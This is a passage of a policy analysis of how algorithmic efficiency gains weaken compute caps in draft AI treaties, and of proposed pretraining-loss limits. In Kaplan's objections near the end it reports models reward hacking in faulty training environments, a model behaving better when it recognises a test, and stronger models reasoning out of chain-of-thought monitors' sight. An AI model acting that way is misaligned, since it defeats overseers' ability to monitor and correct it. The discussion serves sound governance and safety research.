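The formula would have predicted something like this. California adopted its law in September 2025, about 14 months before the disclosure. With a gain of 3x a year over that time, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to one of roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods of September 2025. With a gain of 6x a year, it would be equivalent to roughly 8 × 10^26. A strong model below the threshold is unsurprising at either rate, so we can't determine from the disclosure which rate is right. Anthropic would have to publish the compute used for each model for us to determine that.

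Commentators on LessWrong nevertheless drew conclusions about international agreements. One of them, backslashN, applied the worry about small, unmonitored clusters to Plan A, a proposal for a monitored slowdown in which developers would have to publish their algorithmic advances. Plan A treats this as safe as long as inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to exploit the advances.

Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. The commenter suggested that frontier models may need less compute than people thought, or that algorithmic advances may be easier to make. In the formula, the first would lower G and the second would raise r. The disclosure is much better evidence for a lower G. If a leading model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance, a cap of 10^24 is only 30 times lower. The cap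 would then hold for 3.1 years instead of 4.2 if algorithms improve 3x a year, and for 1.1 years instead of 1.5 if they improve 20x a year.

Vladimir Nesov's reply gives rough numbers for particular models. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 series, which ranks below Anthropic's Fable models, initially took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, Nesov thought some of these models had used less than 10^26 operations, probably in 16-bit arithmetic, and on about half as many chips as previously assumed.

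For the stronger Fable 5.0, Nesov supposes a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and guesses that methods developed since then cut the compute needed to about a third. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to reproduce Fable 5.0, a hundred times what either treaty would allow, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov's figures are guesses, but they are a reason not to conclude that a cap of 10^24 FLOP has already failed.

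The disclosure may also make small runs look more self-sufficient than they are. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was distilled partly from the larger Mythos 5, and under a treaty nobody could legally train a new model of that size for distillation. The total for a training run also excludes the experiments used to design it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

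### Whether a cap slows efficiency research

If algorithmic research depends on compute, a cap might slow the progress that erodes it. To test this, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 improvements to pretraining used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from their predecessors. For each one, he took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all the reported experiments, and estimated the total speed of the hardware. Some papers gave too little information for one figure or the other.

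The amounts were often tiny. The table gives a few of his figures, and the last column converts them into time on the 16 unmonitored chips at 40 percent use.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 minutes |
| AdamW | Adjusts the model's parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 46 minutes |
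| Transformer | Provides the basic network design | 4 × 10^19 | 1.7 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 6 hours |
| FlashAttention | Computes a central step of the transformer with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 27 hours |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these are faster ways to get mathematically identical results, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to see whether it would come out better. They did sometimes need a lot of hardware at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's memory among many chips, used the equivalent of 50 H100s.

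Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various compute limits. Limiting researchers to the total compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The two treaties would restrict research even less than these figures suggest, because they limit each training run, while Barnett's operation limit applies to everything a researcher does in a given period. A laboratory could run a hundred experiments of 10^22 FLOP, a total of 10^24, without any of them coming near the ban. The MIRI draft would require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which would supervise research without setting a fixed compute budget for it.

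Research may need more compute than Barnett found. He counted only published experiments that led to something useful. Researchers also spend compute on ideas that fail, and on checking that a promising result still holds in much larger runs. The sample includes no secret methods from companies such as OpenAI and no improvements to reinforcement learning. He also counted every innovation equally, though the transformer was worth far more than most of the others.

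On the other hand, researchers with less compute would presumably waste less of it. They could stop unpromising experiments earlier or run a smaller machine for longer. Barnett also thinks a strict cap could push them towards methods that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small runs. Those methods are the worst kind for a regulator because they increase what a developer can do below the cap.

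Research is also using more compute. For innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations rose by about 2.5x a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the speed of the hardware used rose by 2.1x a year. Computation per dollar rose by only about 1.3x a year, so falling prices don't explain the increase. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Limits at those levels might then slow research, but only if they covered experiments as a whole.

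#### A model in which experiments drive progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute a much larger role. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They write it as

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods and F is a function that turns effective compute into capability. Efficiency then improves according to

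dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, this gives

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithmic progress eventually slows by half too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress has been about 3.5x a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP loosens by a factor of 100 in 3.7 years. Halving the pace reduces the annual gain to the square root of 3.5, about 1.9x, and doubles the time to 7.4 years.

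Even if experimental compute stopped growing altogether, progress would not stop at once, because researchers could still run experiments with the compute they had. Solving the second equation with E constant gives a holding time of

T = (G^β − 1) / (β × ln r)

where r is the yearly gain at the moment of the freeze. With a starting rate of 3.5x and G = 100, the result is 6 years if β is 0.2 and 14 years if β is 0.5. These values of β are only examples, but they show that the benefit of a freeze depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well.

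A cap on training runs, however, restricts training compute (C) but not experimental compute (E). Whitfill and colleagues' main result assumes that the two grow together, and a treaty would break that link. A company that could no longer use its chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP could use them for experiments, and algorithmic progress might then speed up. To produce the slowdown in this model, the treaty would have to limit experimental compute as well.

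Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model by comparing language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used the same methods throughout. Across 30 data points, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

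The test also measures only how training compute affects capability, so it can't confirm the model's assumption that experiments, rather than researchers' labour, set the pace of algorithmic progress.

Barnett and Whitfill's team may both be partly right. Testing an individual idea may take little compute once someone has thought of it, while finding the good ideas among hundreds of bad ones, and checking them at scale, may take most of a company's chips. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute goes into unpublished work. Companies could also publish the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a developer divides its compute among uses, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

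#### When training runs stop growing

A cap could also slow progress by preventing the larger runs in which scale-dependent methods save the most compute. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that adopted the method and then enlarged its runs would see the gain grow, but it would miss most of that gain if its runs stayed small.

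Another of Davidson's invented examples gives a way to estimate the effect on how long a cap holds. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3x. But if it uses the new methods in a run of only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the gain at constant training compute is 2.5x.

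For a cap 100 times below the largest runs, that difference extends the holding time from 4.2 years to 5.0. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but he is considering a company that keeps its training compute at the current level, while either treaty would cut the largest runs by a factor of 100 or more. Methods that help only in large runs would then lose much of their value, so the correction could be larger under a treaty. But developers would have good reason to look for methods that work well at 10^24 FLOP, and nobody has measured how quickly they would find them.

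### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates of r come from periods when people did most of the research. AI systems now do part of it, and an increase in research labour could make a cap loosen faster even if the supply of chips stayed the same. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to their model:

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × ((1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L)

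L is the amount of research labour, and α is labour's share in producing new ideas. If AI systems count as labour, L can grow very quickly. Progress would then continue even if experimental compute were held constant, at a pace that depends on α.

Neither draft treaty's count of training operations includes the work of a finished model that writes code or designs experiments, because the model isn't being trained. Miotti's draft would prohibit the use of any system above the cap, so the most capable models couldn't be used for research. The MIRI draft's limit for existing models covers only further training, so by itself it would leave them available for research.

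The holding-time formula shows what a speed-up would do. If research goes s times as fast, developers make s years of ordinary progress in one, so r becomes r^s and the holding time becomes

T = ln G / (s × ln r)

Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress halves the time a cap holds. At an original rate of 3x a year, a cap a hundredfold below the largest runs would hold for 2.1 years instead of 4.2. At an original rate of 6x, it would hold for 1.3 years instead of 2.6. If the doubling began a year after signature, the cap would hold for 2.6 years at an original rate of 3x.

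Estimates of s differ. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up at about 1.6x for engineering work but only 1.15x to 1.2x for AI progress as a whole. It explains the gap by noting that engineering is only one kind of research labour, that experiments still take compute, and that some progress comes from larger training runs and better data. Algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. If the whole speed-up comes through them, algorithmic progress is about 1.2x to 1.3x as fast, which would shorten a holding time of 4.2 years to between 3.1 and 3.5 years.

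Anthropic expects more than that. In a prospectus amendment filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and explains the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets it at two years of ordinary progress in one year. AI, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

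Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. It did not report that existing models had already produced a doubling. The day before, the company had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that the pace was already close to double. Zinner reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its public risk report in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up during 2025 came from causes other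 than AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

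Anthropic's threshold also measures progress in capabilities, which comes partly from larger training runs, so a doubling doesn't exactly mean s = 2 for algorithms. If total progress doubled while compute kept growing at its old pace, the pace of algorithmic progress would have to more than double. The figures for a halved holding time are best read as a warning of what could happen under a treaty that didn't restrict AI-driven research.

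Public data from OpenAI are also ambiguous, because the faster fall in pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain found with their colleague Tom Cunningham could come from better methods or larger runs. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes, capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much, so the loss is weak evidence of how quickly the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is falling.

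In late November, Tenobrus, a commentator at METR, wrote that gains in compute efficiency seemed to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Tenobrus also argued that loss is a better measure than compute for deciding how fast developers should proceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

A cap could loosen much faster if better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research, which then find still better algorithms on the same chips. Whether this feedback would lead to a software-only intelligence explosion depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the models Davidson describes, progress keeps accelerating if a given percentage increase in research input produces a larger percentage increase in efficiency, and fizzles out if it produces a smaller one. An illustrative chart shows runaway growth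 within five to eight months of full automation, with hardware fixed.

Whitfill's model rules out such an explosion by assuming that experimental compute is the bottleneck. Davidson argues that scale-dependent methods make an explosion less likely, though probably not by much. If one did occur, r would not be constant, and a cap expected to last four years could become ineffective within months.

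Regulators might not notice an acceleration in time. Benchmark results and published models reflect research that people or AI systems did months earlier, so a rate estimated from them can be out of date by the time it is ready. Even Anthropic, with access to its own data, has had this problem. According to Zinner, the company warned investors in October that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact, and a week later said that this had already happened.

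## Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

The obvious way to keep a compute cap effective as algorithms improve is to lower it. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year, regulators can cut the cap to a third of its old level. Developers at the new cap can then do roughly what they could at the old cap a year earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a declining cap in a March 2023 TIME magazine article that called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would limit the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use to train an AI system, and would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. Yudkowsky didn't say where the cap should start or how fast it should fall. The two draft treaties set a starting level but leave the rate to later decisions.

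### Procedures in the two draft treaties

Article III of Miotti's treaty requires states to meet in Geneva a year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. In the same article, states recognise that dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time" because of algorithmic progress and other improvements. This recognition would help anyone arguing for a lower threshold, since a state that had ratified the treaty could hardly claim that 10^24 FLOP was meant to be permanent.

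Article VI describes an international agency that would act on the review by adjusting both the Moratorium Threshold and the lower Danger Threshold. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But Article VI only commits states to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency. Until it exists, their only forum is the yearly conference, where under Article X they "discuss possible changes" to the threshold. None of the three articles specifies how many votes a change needs, how large it should be, or what happens if states can't agree. In practice, the cap would stay at 10^24 FLOP until states agreed to change it.

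The MIRI draft relies first on a low cap, which Scher and colleagues chose because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms to make models trained at the cap more capable before an agreement takes effect. The cap is not far below the compute used to train some existing models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A fivefold efficiency gain would let a developer at the cap match either model. That would take about 18 months if efficiency improves 3x a year, and a little over six months if it improves 20x a year.

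The draft also gives inspectors a way to track how algorithms improve. Developers would need approval for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would know each run's exact compute, code and data. Outside researchers must now guess at most of this. Inspectors could compare this year's runs with last year's at the same size and directly measure the gain in capability.

Changing the cap would be quick by the standards of international law. The Director-General, the agreement's chief official, could change it for thirty days in an emergency. The Executive Council would decide on any lasting change. Its first members are the United States and China, and each member has a veto. Scher and colleagues deliberately require few parties to agree so that the agreement can adapt.

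Thirty days of ordinary progress make little difference. Training efficiency rises by about 9 percent in that time if it grows 3x a year, and by 28 percent if it grows 20x a year. The emergency power is more useful against a sudden jump in efficiency. If someone published a method as valuable as the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, the cap would have to drop at once to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Council would then have a month to agree to keep it there.

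### Update rules in existing laws

The EU and California can also change their thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the Act itself. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

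California's procedure is weaker. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

Neither procedure has yet changed a threshold. The EU's is still 10^25 FLOP and California's is still 10^26. Anthropic's proposal to lower the American threshold to 10^25 would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year.

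These rules are a poor model for a treaty anyway, because they can move a threshold in either direction. Both laws aim to cover models at or near the frontier. A regulator with that aim has a reason to raise the threshold when the largest training runs grow, so that the law doesn't cover ordinary models, and a reason to lower it when algorithms improve. A treaty meant to keep capability from increasing has no reason to consider the size of the largest runs elsewhere.

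### The lowering schedule

To hold the effective compute of a capped run constant, regulators have to divide the cap by the yearly efficiency gain every year:

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

Here C(0) is the cap at signing, t is the number of years since then, and r is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The formula is a rearrangement of the holding-time formula. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would let developers match an older 10^26 FLOP run after 4.2 years. To prevent this, the cap has to fall to 10^22 FLOP by that date. At 6x a year, it has to fall that far in 2.6 years.

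| Years after signature | Cap in FLOP if r = 3 | If r = 6 | If r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 6.3 × 10^18 |

The last column can't be a serious plan, because after four years it would ban any training run that would take a single H100 chip, at 40 percent utilization, more than about four and a half hours. But it does show how strongly the cap depends on r.

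If regulators lower the cap only at yearly meetings, algorithms keep improving between cuts, so just before each meeting a run at the cap is r times as effective as the drafters intended. To stay below a given level all year, regulators have to set the cap at the start of each year to what it should be at the end. If algorithms improve 3x a year, developers in January can then use only a third of the compute that level would otherwise allow, and at 20x only a twentieth. Monthly cuts written into the treaty would avoid most of this.

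A rate of algorithmic progress measured while training runs were growing may also be wrong when they are shrinking. Methods that work better at larger scales would lose part of their benefit each time the cap fell, so a schedule based on historical rates could lower the cap more than necessary. Distillation could instead make the cuts too small. If the cap falls fast enough, new models never surpass the strongest ones from before the treaty, so developers can keep using those older models as teachers.

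### Why a falling cap is hard to maintain

Suppose the agency assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and the true figure is 6x. The effective compute of a capped run then doubles every year despite the cuts to the cap, and after three years it is eight times what the drafters meant to allow. If the true figure is 20x, it is 44 times too high after two years. If the agency instead assumed 20x when the true figure was 3x, the cap would be 44 times too low after two years, and developers would have good grounds for complaint. Credible estimates of catch-up progress range from 2x to 200x, so both sides in such a dispute could cite research.

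Measurements also arrive late. If the agency's estimate reflects the methods of a year ago, and methods improve at a steady 3x a year, a run at the cap is always three times as effective as intended. A low starting cap can compensate for that constant error, but not for an acceleration, because the agency would keep cutting the cap at the old rate while methods improved at the new one.

The veto is a more awkward problem. The United States and China would each want one to stop the other from raising the cap. But better algorithms raise the effective limit without any vote. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a two-year deadlock in the Council has the same effect as raising the cap ninefold. A state that wanted a looser cap could therefore delay cuts by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Drafters could instead write the yearly cut into the treaty and require agreement to stop it.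 Negotiators would then have to settle the rate in advance, and they are less likely to agree on that than on any other figure.

Even if everyone accepts the schedule for lowering the cap, ordinary computers will eventually be able to exceed it. One H100 chip working at 40 percent of its rated speed does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so once the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP, the chip's owner could break the treaty in nine and a half months. The graphics card in a good gaming computer is roughly a tenth as fast and does about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The cap falls to 10^21 FLOP after 6.3 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, 3.9 years at 6x and 2.3 years at 20x.

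The thresholds below the cap would have to come down too. If the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold stayed a factor of 100 below the cap, it would be at 10^20 FLOP when the cap reached 10^22. A single H100 can do that much computation in about three days, so inspectors would have to approve a large share of the experiments at any university with a machine learning group. Leaving the Monitored Threshold where it was would eliminate the monitored range.

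The two drafts differ in how a lower cap would affect models that developers have already trained. Miotti's Article II bans the possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as their development. Each cut would therefore make some lawful models illegal, including models trained under the previous year's cap. Companies would have to delete products that customers depended on, and nobody could collect the copies of any model whose parameters were already public. The MIRI draft limits only new training, so its cuts would be much easier to carry out, but models trained under earlier, looser caps would stay in use.

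### Using pretraining loss as the limit

Most of these difficulties come from having to know r. Limiting a model's performance instead of its compute would remove that need. If a treaty forbade developers to push a model's pretraining loss below some value, they would reach that value with less compute as methods improved, and would have to stop there. The permitted compute would then fall at the true rate, without a conference having to vote on it.

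A limit on a model's loss is harder for outsiders to check than a compute cap, because an inspector needs access to the model to measure the loss. Developers can usually forecast the loss before a large run and can test the model at intervals during training, so they could at least stop before reaching the limit.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits of this kind for the leading developers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that nearly everything AI models can do draws on how well they learned to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. To measure this, testers give the model a text that it hasn't seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

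loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and perplexity is e raised to the loss. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss again. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent.

#### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The next limit and milestone would then follow. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full.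 It names no first limit, but says to expect further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The table adds later models from 机器之心's account, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index.

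| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not public |

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer pace, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.732 to Pachocki's window in two and a half to four months, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the older pace.

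In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks Cotra and Denain should have included a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then in March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger runs followed on chips that were already in place. If that is right, part of the curve is steep because OpenAI was clearing a backlog, and the pace may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, as Mowshowitz reports. Still, Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then from 0.250 to 0.225 in seven months of 2026.

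Anthropic's far lower numbers aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the two companies used different test texts and split them into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. This makes each token easier to predict, so a single limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic's models first. Measuring loss per character corrects for this. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 200 over a passage of 1,000 characters. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63, but both have a loss of 0.20 per character. Staff at OpenAI replied to Davidmanheim that they could easily make this adjustment. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also expect that a reasonable third party could build a shared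 test set without much trouble.

Choosing the limit is harder, because people can't tell from a loss of 0.70 which abilities will appear. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's chart each capability would fall. Pachocki argues that loss can give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for, and that it doesn't max out the way benchmarks do.

Pachocki also acknowledges that the floor, the loss that no model could avoid, is unknown. If it were 0.65, going from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 40 percent of the remaining avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove 5 percent. A regulator therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a small drop is a large improvement.

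#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published its loss curve in return. He agrees that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and he considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In the table above, a limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, even though o3 was stronger by 12 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

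*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests how fast a loss limit would loosen. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model underneath each one. He fitted a straight-line formula that predicts capability from that loss and the release date. With loss held fixed, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 percent of that yearly improvement would have continued under a loss limit, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent.

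Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' private models. Also, no one limited loss during those 18 months. With a limit, developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the surviving share could well be higher. But further reinforcement learning may need better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter systems despite the limit.

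A loss limit automatically accounts only for efficiency gains in pretraining. Regulators would still have to tighten it over time, or add a second limit, to offset gains in reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several of his examples. A company could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train the model towards an additional goal besides predicting the next token. It could also let the format of its training data drift away from that of the test. The product might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To look weak on a general capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than these changes to training.

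In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never outputs the letter Z, so it assigns Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, even if the model is otherwise very capable. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but probably not every subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest having auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear even to an honest auditor, such as when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons.

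Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, though a developer could easily game it by deliberately making its score worse. Loss is certainly easier to game than compute, since the developer may give up nothing by doing this.

Kaplan's last objection concerns safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they may apply much heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper model. They might even do ordinary next-token training in the later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment gives rewards incorrectly, the model can learn to pursue a high score instead of doing the task, and more intense training makes this worse. Some recent alignment incidents at the company involved faulty environments.

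Kaplan gives results from an automated audit of four models, post-trained in the same period, as evidence that strong pretraining helps. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Four models from one company are a small sample. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

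The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's main worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't see it. OpenAI has found that its models can do a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. He concludes that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk, but the published data can't show whether he is right. His argument is stronger against using loss as the only limit than against using it at all.

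Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Developers would also track a model's capability after all stages of training, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of AI research still done by people. Evaluators working inside each company would test its unreleased models. The company would also wait some days after finishing a new model before using it for AI research.

#### Methods that pile up behind a limit

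Larsen and colleagues support even a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They worry most that developers would keep finding better methods during that time without fully using them. Lorica notes the same concern on Anthropic's side of the exchange.

Lowering the compute cap as algorithms improve can keep permitted models from getting stronger, but it leaves a growing incentive to abandon the cap. Suppose methods become 6x as efficient each year and regulators lower the cap to match for two years. Models trained at the cap would be no stronger than at the start, but the methods would be 36 times as efficient. A state that left the treaty and trained with 10^26 FLOP would get a model that used to take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A thief who stole the methods could do the same with that much compute.

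Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay can still be worthwhile, because the faster progress afterwards may not cancel out the time gained, and governments might lift the limit slowly or not at all. But they would favour a loss limit much more if it came with restrictions on algorithmic progress in pretraining.

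## Drafting a ban on efficiency research

The MIRI draft would restrict both training runs and the research that makes a compute cap less effective. If this worked, methods would improve more slowly, so regulators would have less progress to offset by lowering the cap, and fewer unused methods would accumulate while the cap was in place. The research restriction is in Article VIII, supported by a list of approved techniques in Article IV.

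Scher and colleagues, who drafted the proposed ban, call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend it only by arguing that nothing milder would work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

### Three reasons for a ban

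The drafters' first reason for the ban is that algorithms keep improving. At 3x a year, the historical rate the drafters use, the cluster needed to train a given model shrinks by two thirds each year. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters to keep the same control over what people can build. The draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips would have to fall below a single chip after about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would need to watch home computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and would consider wrong even if it were.

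Faster progress makes this argument stronger. At Scher's forecast of 20x a year, the limit would fall below one chip in 11 months.

However, a ban wouldn't stop all of that progress. Developers catch up partly by adopting methods that others already use and by distilling existing models, neither of which requires new research. Some research into new methods might also continue. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminalization would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

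If research effort fell to 10 percent of its current level and progress slowed in proportion, an efficiency gain of 3x a year would become about 1.12x. A compute cap set 100 times below the largest training runs would then hold for 42 years instead of 4.2. That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas first. If the pace of progress depends on the square root of effort, the cap would hold for 13 years. Both results would be large improvements, but they assume that AI systems don't replace the researchers who stopped.

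The second reason is that progress sometimes jumps, as it did with the transformer. If efficiency otherwise improves 3x a year, another jump of that size would shorten a holding time of 4.2 years to 2.4. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the transformer used far less compute than would require a report, so a compute cap would give no warning of a successor.

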